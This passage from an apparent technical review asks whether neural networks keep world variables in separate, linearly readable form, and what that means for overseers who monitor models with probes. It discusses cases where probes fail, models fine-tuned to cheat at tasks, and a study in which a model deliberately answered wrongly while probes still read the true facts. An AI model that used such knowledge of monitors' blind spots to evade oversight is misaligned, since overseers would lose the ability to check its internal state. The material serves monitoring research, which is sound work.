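These figures probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found much more stability. It tested models on 20 factual questions, asked neutrally and with two irrelevant cues, and sampled each version 20 times. Every frontier model took a single position on at least 17 questions, and half did so on all 20. But models with narrow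 extra training, on insecure code or on ways to cheat at tasks, didn't hold to one position on any question. Models that overseers find consistent may therefore not remain so after such training.

None of these tests shows directly how well frontier models recombine parts. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so a correct answer may come from recombination or from a similar training example. A wrong answer may come from failing to combine the parts or from failing to recognize one of them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the errors involved visual perception. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model could understand how to combine position, colour and order and still misread a letter. Extra reasoning time helped much less with such visual questions than with text, which suggests that many of the remaining errors come from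 recognizing the parts rather than combining them.

Differences in training data also help explain why small networks and frontier systems can give such different results. A frontier model's training data includes most common parts in many combinations, and Redhardt and colleagues' networks succeeded under that condition. The small networks in SCAN were trained on "jump" in only one combination. But in real-world data some parts appear more often than others, and nobody has a list of all the parts. Redhardt and colleagues note that it is still an open question which training sets are sufficient for real data. A frontier model can therefore recombine common parts fluently but fail on some rare ones, and its average score will mostly reflect the common ones.

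### Why rare failures matter to an overseer

An overseer who reads a model's latent state relies on that state representing the situation correctly. If the model represents a combination incorrectly, even a perfect probe will reproduce the error. The probe may also fail when the model does, because an unusual combination can produce internal activity unlike anything in the probe's training examples. The overseer would then lose the readout when the model's decisions are least reliable.

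Errors also add up in a readout that covers many variables. If a monitor reads each of twenty variables correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its whole description is correct only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If the errors cluster, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*, more of the descriptions will be entirely correct, but the faulty ones will come from the same few situations. A test on randomly chosen plant records could easily miss a situation that occurs once a year.

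Overseers can look for such situations by varying a scenario slightly, such as by draining the tank in a simulator or silencing an alarm, and asking the model several times what will happen next. Where its answers change without good reason, they should collect more labels and check the probe separately. Stable, correct answers are weaker evidence that the probe works, because a network with a joint code can respond correctly to a combination that the probe misreads.

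## Does success on new combinations force a model to keep its variables separate?

A monitor trained on some combinations of variables will read the others correctly only if the model's internal activity is suitably arranged. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) derive the required arrangement for image models in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. In the models they study, an encoder turns a picture into a vector called an embedding, and a linear readout uses the embedding to classify each concept in the picture, such as colour or shape. Their theorem implies that if readouts trained on some combinations work on all of them and agree with one another, then each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, and different concepts vary along perpendicular directions. Researchers call such a sum a linear factorization. With perpendicular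 directions, it is the factored code of the plant example, possibly shifted, rotated and stretched.

### Three requirements

Suppose pictures vary in k concepts with n values each, which makes nᵏ combinations. The encoder stays fixed. Someone labels a selection of combinations and trains a readout, which scores every value of every concept and reports the highest-scoring ones. Uselis and colleagues require three things:

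- *divisibility*: for every combination, there are embeddings that would make the readout report it;
- *transferability*: a readout trained on any valid selection classifies all nᵏ combinations correctly;
- *stability*: readouts trained on different valid selections give the same probabilities for every concept in every picture.

Transferability already implies divisibility, which they list separately because it limits how small the embedding can be.

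The theorem is about two-valued concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. It holds for two definitions of a valid selection. One is any selection of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of them. The other is a starting combination plus k more that each change one concept. For the plant's valve, alarm and tank, that means five combinations or four. If the requirements hold for every valid selection, each concept i has two vectors, u_{i,0} and u_{i,1}, such that the embedding of combination c is

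z_c = u_{1,c₁} + … + u_{k,c_k}, with (u_{i,1} − u_{i,0}) · (u_{j,1} − u_{j,0}) = 0 for i ≠ j.

The plant's joint code fails the second requirement because a probe trained on seven combinations misread the eighth. The theorem's converse also holds, so if the embeddings have this form, readouts trained on any valid selection transfer and agree.

### How the proof works

Gradient descent on this loss approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The readout's weight vector w is parallel to the shortest line across the gap. One can scale w so that the examples at the edges of the gap score +1 and −1.

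If a selection starts from a full tank and changes one variable at a time, only one of its examples has an empty tank. That example is the only member of its class, so it must lie at the edge of the gap and score exactly +1. Every combination is the only member of its class in some valid selection, and stability means that all valid selections yield the same readout. So every combination with an empty tank scores exactly +1 for "tank empty" and every combination with a full tank scores −1, regardless of the valve and alarm.

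The shortest line across the gap runs from the odd one out to a weighted average of the other examples. Uselis and colleagues compare this selection with a second one that starts from the odd one out. The line must be the same in both. If the average included an example with a different valve position, the line would have to raise the valve's score in one selection and lower it in the other. One line can't do both, so the average can contain only the example that differs in the tank alone. Emptying the tank therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, 2w/‖w‖². Every other concept also has its own fixed shift, so the embedding is a sum of these shifts. Emptying the tank also leaves the valve's score unchanged, so the tank's shift is perpendicular to the valve's.

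This proof relies heavily on stability. Suppose opening the valve shifts the embedding by (3, 0) and emptying the tank shifts it by (1, 3), so the two shifts aren't perpendicular. Probe A learns from the first three rows of the table below, and probe B learns from the first, second and fourth. Both use the maximum-margin boundary, and the last two columns give each probe's probability that the tank is empty.

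| Valve | Tank | Embedding | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | full | (0, 0) | 27% | 17% |
| open | full | (3, 0) | 27% | 27% |
| closed | empty | (1, 3) | 73% | 60% |
| open | empty | (4, 3) | 73% | 73% |

Both probes classify the tank correctly in all four rows, including the row left out of their training. The code violates stability only because the probes differ in confidence. If emptying the tank shifted the embedding by (0, 3), they would agree everywhere. An overseer who needs correct answers and can tolerate some variation in confidence therefore doesn't need perpendicular directions.

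Without stability, embeddings need not even be sums of per-concept vectors. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly but that no such sum can reproduce. In some of them, many points lie so close to a boundary that a slight disturbance would change the reading.

### How much room a factored code needs

For k concepts with n values each, a linear factorization describes all nᵏ embeddings with n·k vectors. Two concepts with 24 values each have 24² = 576 combinations but need only 48 vectors. dSprites, one of the data sets in the 2026 study, shows simple figures that vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and two coordinates. Its 180,000 combinations need 10 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 49 vectors.

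Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear readouts can classify all combinations of k concepts only if the embedding has at least k dimensions. Each two-valued concept contributes one flat boundary, and the boundaries must divide the space so that every combination has its own region. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions aren't enough for three concepts. The number of values per concept doesn't change the minimum, because a hundred values can lie along one line.

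In experiments that optimized embeddings directly on artificial concepts, ordinary cross-entropy needed close to k dimensions. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about twice as many. A model can easily meet the bound for the plant's twenty variables. The bound becomes a constraint if a model has more concepts than dimensions and all their combinations can occur, because then no set of linear readouts can get every combination right.

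### How factored are real image models?

The 2026 study measured three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions, while DINO learns from pictures alone. To find the vector for a value such as "red", Uselis and colleagues average the embeddings of all the red pictures. They then shift the embeddings so that their mean is zero and compute

R² = 1 − Σ‖z_c − (u_{1,c₁} + … + u_{k,c_k})‖² / Σ‖z_c‖².

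A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce the embeddings exactly. The score is computed only on the part of each embedding that trained probes use, because encoders also record things that aren't labeled in the data set. All directions are first rescaled to equal variance so that one dominant concept can't inflate the score.

The models scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network with random weights. Each model beat the random network on each data set, but much of the variation remained unexplained and was spread over many directions. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity (ignoring sign) of about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 for the random network.

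The R² scores are hard to interpret on their own. Uselis and colleagues give an example in which the embeddings carry no information about one of two concepts and still score 0.564 after rescaling. The score also depends on which combinations the probes were trained on. If one trained probes on all eight combinations of the plant's joint code and kept only the part of the code they use, that part would be perfectly factored and score 1. Uselis and colleagues found that scores rise sharply when the probes' training data approaches the full set of combinations, but the ranking of the models stayed the same across smaller training sets.

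The link to accuracy is better evidence. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. On all three main data sets, models with higher factorization scores had more accurate probes, and the correlation persisted when they trained the probes on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. However, the correlation could partly reflect better models doing better on both measures. Because it concerns the accuracy of the probes, an overseer can learn something from it about readability but little about how a model itself behaves on new combinations.

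### Variety in the training data

The 2026 theorem takes the encoder as given. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues studied what makes an encoder learn a factored code. They trained image networks from scratch to recognize two concepts at once, such as a digit and its colour, and left some combinations out of the training data.

Quadrupling the number of training pictures without adding combinations left accuracy 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. That test was very hard because each value appeared in only one combination, so nothing in the pictures distinguished a digit from its colour. In a fairer comparison, which kept the data set the same size, accuracy on unseen combinations improved when each concept had more values. It also improved when each value appeared in more combinations.

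The internal code changed as the share of combinations in the training data grew:

| Share of combinations seen | Probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Internal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | about chance | entangled |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | partly factored |
| over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most data sets | R² above 0.8, nearly perpendicular |

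In the middle range, the concepts were decodable but not fully separate, so probes trained on fewer combinations might have failed on the rest.

Seeing 75% of the combinations is feasible for two concepts but not for a plant with a million. The share needed may fall as the number of combinations grows, since Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks their networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Web data doesn't automatically provide this variety. Most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures.

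Once a code is factored, a classifier can be trained with very few labels. The 2025 study proves that two labelled combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right, provided that the concepts' vectors are linearly independent (apart from the shift that any such sum allows). For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. This works because the embeddings of the labelled combinations determine the rest. In the table of valve and tank positions, adding "open, full" to "closed, empty" and subtracting "closed, full" gives (3, 0) + (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (4, 3), the embedding of "open, empty". The labelled combinations also have to link all the values, just as Redhardt and colleagues' training tasks had to link all the modules.

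When the researchers tried this on pretrained models with two combinations per value, the results depended on the concept. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. The best model exceeded 90% on some concept in every data set, but no model did so on all of them.

### A condition on the network's own computation

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a network's success on new combinations to be guaranteed, with a proof checked by computer. The condition has three parts. The network's components must be connected in the same way as the steps of the task. Each internal value must correspond to only one true intermediate result. And there must be no more internal values than true ones, so that the network doesn't represent the same result differently in different contexts.

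As an example, Li trained networks to report whether an odd number of three inputs were on, showing them six of the eight possible combinations. A network can do this in two steps, first checking whether inputs 1 and 2 differ, then comparing the answer with input 3. A network built to follow these steps, with noise and a penalty on large activations to remove redundant detail, got both remaining combinations right in all 25 runs. An ordinary fully connected network fit the training data perfectly but got both wrong every time. Removing any one of the three parts of the condition also reduced accuracy on the new combinations to zero.

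A network that meets Li's condition has something close to explicit state variables. Each intermediate result has its own code, which stays the same in every context and feeds the next step. But the proof that the condition is necessary assumes that a network can guarantee success only if each component receives inputs it also received in training. The proof then uses the successful network's own steps as the correct description of the task, and these may differ from the steps people have in mind. In the three-input example, a network could first check whether inputs 2 and 3 differ and then bring in input 1. The six training examples cover every input its two components would need, so it could also meet the condition. An overseer looking for a unit that compares inputs 1 and 2 wouldn't find one in that network.

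Li describes knowledge of the task's structure as the main obstacle, since the designer has to build that structure into the network. The method in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) requires less detailed knowledge. It divides a late layer of the network into groups of units and allows only one unit per group to be active. If there is one group for each hidden variable and one unit for each of its values, and the network perfectly solves enough varied tasks, each group must represent exactly one variable. An overseer would still have to work out which variable each group represents. In the paper's first experiment, with five variables of five values each, training found a perfect solution in three of five runs. Similar representations also emerged when the groups didn't match the variables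 exactly.

### What the theorem leaves out for world models

The 2026 theorem assumes much of what an overseer would like to establish. Its assumption, transferability, means that a linear probe trained on a few combinations reads all the others correctly, so the concepts are already decodable and separate in the sense used here. The theorem adds the exact geometry, but it doesn't show that a network that acts correctly in new situations must allow such probes.

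Uselis and colleagues apply their result to a network's own outputs by treating everything before the last linear layer as the encoder. This works for a classifier, whose outputs are the concepts. A plant controller's outputs are actions, and its last layer may contain only the information needed to choose between them. The controller could open the right valve in every new situation without having a separate direction for the tank in that layer. Real encoders also train once, on one data set, so no one observes whether readouts from every valid selection would agree.

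The theorem also covers only static concepts, and it doesn't cover which attribute belongs to which object. A code can therefore be factored in this sense without showing whether the guard or the thief is in the vault.

Extending the result to world models would first require defining new combinations for a world that changes. *AnyGoal* (2026) does this by describing each state as a list of factors, such as an object's position or the pose of a robot's hand, and defining compositional generalization over sequences of states and actions. The next step would be to prove that success in predicting or controlling such sequences makes the factors linearly readable. The proof would have to allow for small errors and disagreements, because no trained model meets the stability requirement exactly.

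Vafidis and colleagues provide part of such a proof by deriving linear readability from an agent's answers to many questions. They show that if the agent makes small independent errors, the error in the recovered variables shrinks as the number of questions grows. They also trained a decoder on three quarters of a two-variable space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it explained 96% of the variation, compared with 97% when trained on the whole space. The network stored its estimate as a point on a two-dimensional sheet of stable states and moved the point as evidence arrived. But the true situation stayed fixed during each trial and only the agent's estimate changed, whereas a tank can drain while the agent watches.

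Experiments on moving scenes suggest that results for fixed states won't automatically carry over to changing ones. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) describes a world model with a separate branch for each of two moving things. Switching off a branch damaged readings of its own object's state most, but it also damaged readings of the other's. An early version reconstructed individual observations better than a comparable model without this design, but did worse when the researchers combined its codes to reconstruct held-out pairs of movements.

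## Do networks trained only to predict split the world into parts?

Vafidis and colleagues' networks learned separate variables because they had to answer many questions about the same situation. Large language models are instead trained mostly to predict the next token of a text, a task that doesn't label the variables behind the text. Two recent lines of research have reached conflicting conclusions about what such training produces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers represented each hidden part of their training data in its own place. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained to reproduce a picture represented its parts in fragments and mixed them together.

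### What a predictor has to track

Shai and colleagues generated their training data with hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random, with fixed probabilities, and it emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols usually can't tell which state the process is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each possible state. This list of probabilities is the predictive vector η, and each new symbol x updates it:

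η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row s and column s′ of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state s emits x and moves to state s′. The **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two histories with the same η lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so a perfect predictor needs to store only η.

An observer's probabilities for the hidden states of a three-state process can be described with two numbers, because the three probabilities sum to 1. Five such processes running side by side have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so giving a probability for every combination takes 242 numbers. But 5 × 2 = 10 numbers are enough if the probability of each combination is the product of the five separate probabilities. If this is true at the start, it stays true when the processes are *conditionally independent*,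 which means that the matrix for each token is a tensor product of one matrix per process. An observer who has seen the token can then update the estimate for each process without using the estimates for the others.

The processes can meet this condition even if they influence one another. Suppose a plant's alarm circuit follows different rules depending on the tank's gauge reading. If that reading is part of the token, the observer knows which rule applies and can update its estimates of the tank and the alarm circuit separately.

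### Five processes behind 432 tokens

In the main experiment, three of the processes emitted one of three symbols at each step and two emitted one of four. Shai and colleagues turned each combination of five symbols into a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer received sequences of eight tokens and learned to predict the next one, with no indication that each token stood for five symbols.

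Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in the network's activity. After training, it took 11. By this measure, a factored code would need 10 dimensions and a joint code 135. Linear regression also recovered all five predictive vectors from the residual stream. This network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but a network with 480 also learned a factored code, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the result.

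To check whether the five parts were separate, the experimenters varied one process at a time, held the symbols of the other four fixed, and recorded the directions the activity moved in. The five sets of directions spanned a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. The two counts would be equal if the sets didn't overlap, so the parts were nearly but not completely separate. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any further processing, were already divided in the same way. When the experimenters made each process depend on the ones before it, in a way that kept them conditionally independent, the network again used about 10 dimensions.

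The set-up may have made factoring unusually easy. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's last step computes these logarithms, up to a constant, as a linear function of its final vector. A vector with one part per process suits that step exactly, whereas ordinary text doesn't factor so neatly. Shai and colleagues also knew what the five processes were, so they could calculate the correct predictive vectors to use in their regressions. They say that finding such subspaces without this knowledge will require new tools.

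*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that was closer to real language and steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map from the model's residual stream recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. But the study planted only one variable, so it couldn't test whether the model represents different variables separately.

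Recurrent networks factored less sharply than the transformer. A simple one with 32 units matched it, with 10 dimensions covering about 95% of the variance, but one with 64 units needed about 16 dimensions. The LSTM, a more elaborate type, already used more dimensions at 32 units. Even so, a recurrent network with 256 units, enough for the whole joint code, ended up much closer to the factored code. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) suggests that training the recurrent connections matters. In its experiments, a network with only its input and output weights trained looked factored after one observation but became entangled as evidence accumulated, while a fully trained network stayed factored.

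### Factoring at a cost

Shai and colleagues then changed the task so that factoring would be incorrect. They replaced a share ε of the tokens with random ones, without marking which ones. This makes the observer's beliefs about the processes depend on one another, even though the processes remain independent.

A small example shows why. A plant's valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and its tank equally likely to be full or empty. One message reports both, and each half of the message is right 90% of the time. The message says "open, empty". If half of all messages are replaced by one of the four possible messages at random, the correct probabilities change as follows:

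| | Open, empty | Open, full | Closed, empty | Closed, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages replaced | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Half of messages replaced | 53% | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Product of the separate beliefs | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |

In the second row, the valve is open with probability 70% and the tank is empty with probability 70%. A factored code keeps only these two numbers, and multiplying them gives the third row, which is wrong. If the observer then learns that the valve is closed, the message was probably random, so the chance of an empty tank should drop to 57%. The factored code would leave it at 70%. A monitor that reads only separate variables would miss this dependence, just as the monitor in the vault example could not show whether the theft and the cut alarm occurred together.

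At every noise level from 0 to 50%, the transformers' activity first contracted to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. The networks added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy only later. With up to 5% noise, the final result hardly differed from the result without noise. From 10% upwards, the networks used more dimensions as noise increased, but even at 50% the spread of their activity resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

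Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers prefer to factor even when it makes their predictions worse. A more modest explanation that also fits is that gradient descent first learns whatever reduces errors fastest, which here is the state of each process, and learns the correlations later because they help less. The dimension count doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because even in the noise-free run the activity fell below ten dimensions before settling at 11. Either way, the end of training matters more to overseers than the beginning, since a deployed model has trained long enough to leave the factored stage.

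### Two networks that draw the same skull

The opposing evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program mutated and combined the networks behind them. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent produced a skull, and its ancestors had been symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

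Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then took the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. The only input is a position, so each unit's responses to all possible inputs form a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetric in the early layers and stayed so, and different units dealt with the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's pictures were a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the final layer.

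The experimenters also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. Changing any single weight in the trained network only distorted the skull. The evolved apple network had a weight that swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle a regularity that one should handle, such as the skull's symmetry, and entangled because things that should vary separately change together. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce the fractured kind, in large models as well as small ones.

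Looking at single units and weights would miss any parts that lie along combinations of units, so the experimenters rotated each layer's axes to the directions of greatest variance. This made the patterns only slightly tidier. When they also changed weights along random directions, the evolved network still produced sensible skulls, while the trained one produced distortions. A random search could have missed a few clean directions, but the choice of axes alone clearly doesn't explain the difference between the networks.

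The evidence about large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting each. GPT-4 could do both, but they argue that a corrected error may mean either that the procedures merged or that the model has more patches covering more cases. That is true, but if right answers can't count against the hypothesis, wrong answers can't do much to support it, so testing it requires looking inside the models.

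### Can gradient descent find the cleaner solution?

Later work suggests that it can, with help from pruning. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures and repeatedly removed units whose responses nearly duplicated those of others in the same layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clear symmetry. Three standard ways of pruning to the same size produced nothing similar. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture.

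Do and colleagues scored a network by the share of its weights that could be changed slightly with an AI model still recognizing the object. This is a rough measure, since a weight with no effect at all would also count. The clean structure disappeared when they trained one network on only three pictures at once.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network during training that tries to compress and reconstruct the first one's activity. They penalized the first network for activity the second couldn't reconstruct. With this penalty, a network trained on the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. A transformer learning division modulo 97 also needed only about one-twelfth as many steps to generalize to problems it hadn't seen as one trained with the usual penalty on large weights. But activity that compresses well isn't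 necessarily divided into separate parts. Kumar and colleagues make this point, noting that the shortest description of a skull might not include a way to make it wink or open its jaw.

The difference also affects how much networks forget when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on some of their inputs and tested how well they still handled the rest. Networks with more cleanly separated parts forgot substantially less, provided that the new data fitted the way they had divided up the task. If retraining on some inputs disturbs the rest of a network, it may well invalidate an overseer's existing probes too.

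### Why prediction doesn't determine the variables

Even a network that does divide the world neatly may divide it differently from its overseers. Suppose the temperatures of two tanks vary independently around their normal values, by amounts a and b that follow the same bell curve. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anything that can be calculated from a and b can also be calculated from u and v, so a model built on u and v can assign every set of sensor readings the same probability as a model built on a and b. No amount of such data is evidence for one pair over the other.

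In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any set of independent hidden factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many ways of mixing every factor with every other produce new independent factors that fit the observations equally well. So a method that sees only unlabelled observations can't be guaranteed to recover the original factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods and found that random starting values and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

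An overseer with labels for the variable a can still train a linear probe to read it from the second model, because a = (u + v)/√2. But the theorem also covers nonlinear mixtures, which a linear probe generally can't undo.

Extra assumptions can make the answer unique, usually up to the order and scale of the variables. One is that the sensors mix the hidden variables linearly and at most one variable follows a bell curve. Another concerns how the variables change over time. Suppose that from one hour to the next, the first tank keeps 90% of its deviation and the second keeps 50%, apart from fresh random changes. Then the expected next value of u is 0.7u + 0.2v. Because the future of u depends on v, while a and b each depend only on their own past, a and b are now the better division. If both tanks kept 90%, the expected next value of u would be 0.9u and the two divisions would again be equally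 good. Other assumptions use extra information, such as a known label that shifts each variable's distribution, pairs of observations between which only a few variables changed, or experiments that change one variable at a time. The sparse tasks and the many yes-or-no questions assumed in the theorems on multi-task learning also help make the answer unique.

Lehman and Stanley give an example in which two ways of splitting a function into parts are equally elegant. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| matches one stretch of a triangle wave. One network could store a V shape, with a weight that controls its slope, and another could store a wave, with a weight that controls its frequency. Both networks would fit all the data and count as unified and factored. Lehman and Stanley note that the best choice may depend on what the experimenter had in mind, or that there may be no best choice.

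*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) extends the worry to causal models. One can transform a model's internal variables and adjust its other parts to compensate, so even experiments on observable quantities may not distinguish between different internal mechanisms. Thomas concludes that training a model only to fit observations systematically produces fractured and entangled variables. But the paper has no experiments, and its argument shows only that such training allows these variables. The transformers that tracked five processes show that it doesn't always produce them.

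### What could reconcile the two findings

Differences in the training data probably explain much of the disagreement. In the token sequences, each process varied separately from the others, so a network that mixed them up would keep making errors. The skull network was trained on only one picture, so the mouth never moved, and nothing in the data favored representing it separately from the jaw. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it learns what they have in common, but they haven't tried it. The lack of variation can't explain everything, though, because the skull's symmetry was visible in the single picture and the trained network still drew the two sides by different means.

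The measures differed too. Shai and colleagues measured how a network's activity was arranged, while Kumar and colleagues changed a network's weights and looked at the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says that researchers need to specify whether they are testing that a feature is decodable or that the model uses it. The regressions on the five processes show only that the predictive vectors are decodable. The same structure also appears in the embeddings, which suggests that the network uses it, but intervening on one process's subspace would be a better test.

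A network could also pass one test and fail the other. It might record a tank's level along one fixed direction but compute it by different methods in summer and winter. A probe would then work in both seasons, although changing a single weight might spoil only the winter estimate. But separate mechanisms could just as easily record their results along different directions, and then a probe trained on summer data would fail in winter. So fracture is a warning sign for an overseer, but it doesn't prove that the state is unreadable.

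### Does size favour separate parts?

Shai and colleagues expect their result to extend to frontier models because those models face "extreme pressure" to factor. A residual stream with 20,000 dimensions is far too small to hold the joint code for even a plant with twenty two-valued variables, and internet text involves far more variables than that.

Do and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about size. They estimate the share of a network's good solutions that are built from clean parts, and derive an upper limit for a network with W units per layer, L layers and P parts:

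share ≤ W! / ((W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))).

With three parts and three layers, widening the network from 10 units to 100 lowers the limit from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in a million. The paper gives this as a reason why scaling alone tends to produce fractured solutions. The formula is less general than the paper claims, since with two layers the limit rises towards 1 as the network widens. More importantly, the paper acknowledges that most training runs can still end in a small share of the solutions, and it argues that gradient descent favours clean ones. The transformer with 480 dimensions kept its five processes separate despite having far more dimensions than it needed.

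Shai and colleagues' own analysis provides the better objection to the argument from size. Most joint beliefs can't be written as a product of separate beliefs, and most ways of updating beliefs introduce correlations where there were none. Real causes are often correlated in ways that observations don't resolve. A storm makes both a power cut and a flood more likely, so someone who sees neither directly should raise or lower both estimates together. A factored code loses these correlations. Uselis and colleagues found that image models were only partly factored, which is consistent with data that only partly meets the condition for factoring.

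A large model could also take a middle course, storing correlated variables together in small groups and keeping the groups apart. Storing ten pairs of two-valued variables this way takes 10 × 3 = 30 dimensions, only 10 more than a fully factored code, and keeps the correlation within each pair. Pressure to save space therefore rules out one giant joint code but not small groups. In the plant, the tank and the alarm would be an obvious pair, because the alarm normally sounds when the tank runs dry. A probe for the tank could then work whatever the state of the valve, but still misread the tank when it is empty and the alarm is silent.

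## Do language models keep a running record of the situation they read about?

The situations that language models read about can change. For example, a log may record that a tank is full and then that an operator has drained it. A model that kept a running record would update its internal account of the tank at the second entry, and an overseer could read the new value from then on. But a model could instead keep both entries unchanged and work out the tank's level only when something depends on it. Researchers have had some success in reading a model's account of a situation that stays fixed, but have found changing situations harder.

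### Reading statements from activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They limited the texts the model read to names, countries, occupations and foods, with 14 to 60 options in each category. Each text gave six facts about two people.

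The method first finds the words. Each category has a linear probe with one direction per option. For every token, the probe picks the option whose direction best fits the activation, or none if all fit poorly. This gives a list such as Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but doesn't show who has which job.

To match people with jobs, the method relies on an earlier finding that these activations are roughly sums of two vectors:

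activation(Greg) = word(Greg) + link₁ and activation(nurse) = word(nurse) + link₁′.

The first vector identifies the word, and the second is a link that marks which other word it belongs with. "Laura" and "physicist" have a different pair of links. To locate the links, Feng and colleagues moved both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. They then calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute would together restore the right answer. Swapping only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, identified by this calculation, between two names was enough to make the model answer as if the two people had traded attributes. The finished probe assigns each attribute to the name it most resembles within these dimensions.

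Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model's answers unreliable, either by adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite" or by training the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The table compares the model's answers with the probes' outputs. "Overlap" is the number of statements found in both the output and the true list, divided by the number found in either. If one job is given to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

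| Text | Answers: all six right | Probes: all six right | Answers: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, "answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, "answer the opposite" | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, "answer the opposite" | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
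| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probes. In the last row, the probes seldom got a whole text right, but most of their statements were true. In a third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were also biased, but less than the answers. Feng and colleagues take the probes' bias as a sign that stereotypes influence how the model links people to attributes before it answers.

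This is encouraging for monitoring, but the evidence is limited. With three people in the text, the links no longer clearly separated the second from the third. The situations in these texts never changed, and the texts stated every fact, so an overseer could have read the facts without a probe. Because the labels recorded what the text stated, the probes may reflect what the text says rather than what the model treats as true. A similar ambiguity allows a human simulator to pass its training.

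### Boxes whose contents change

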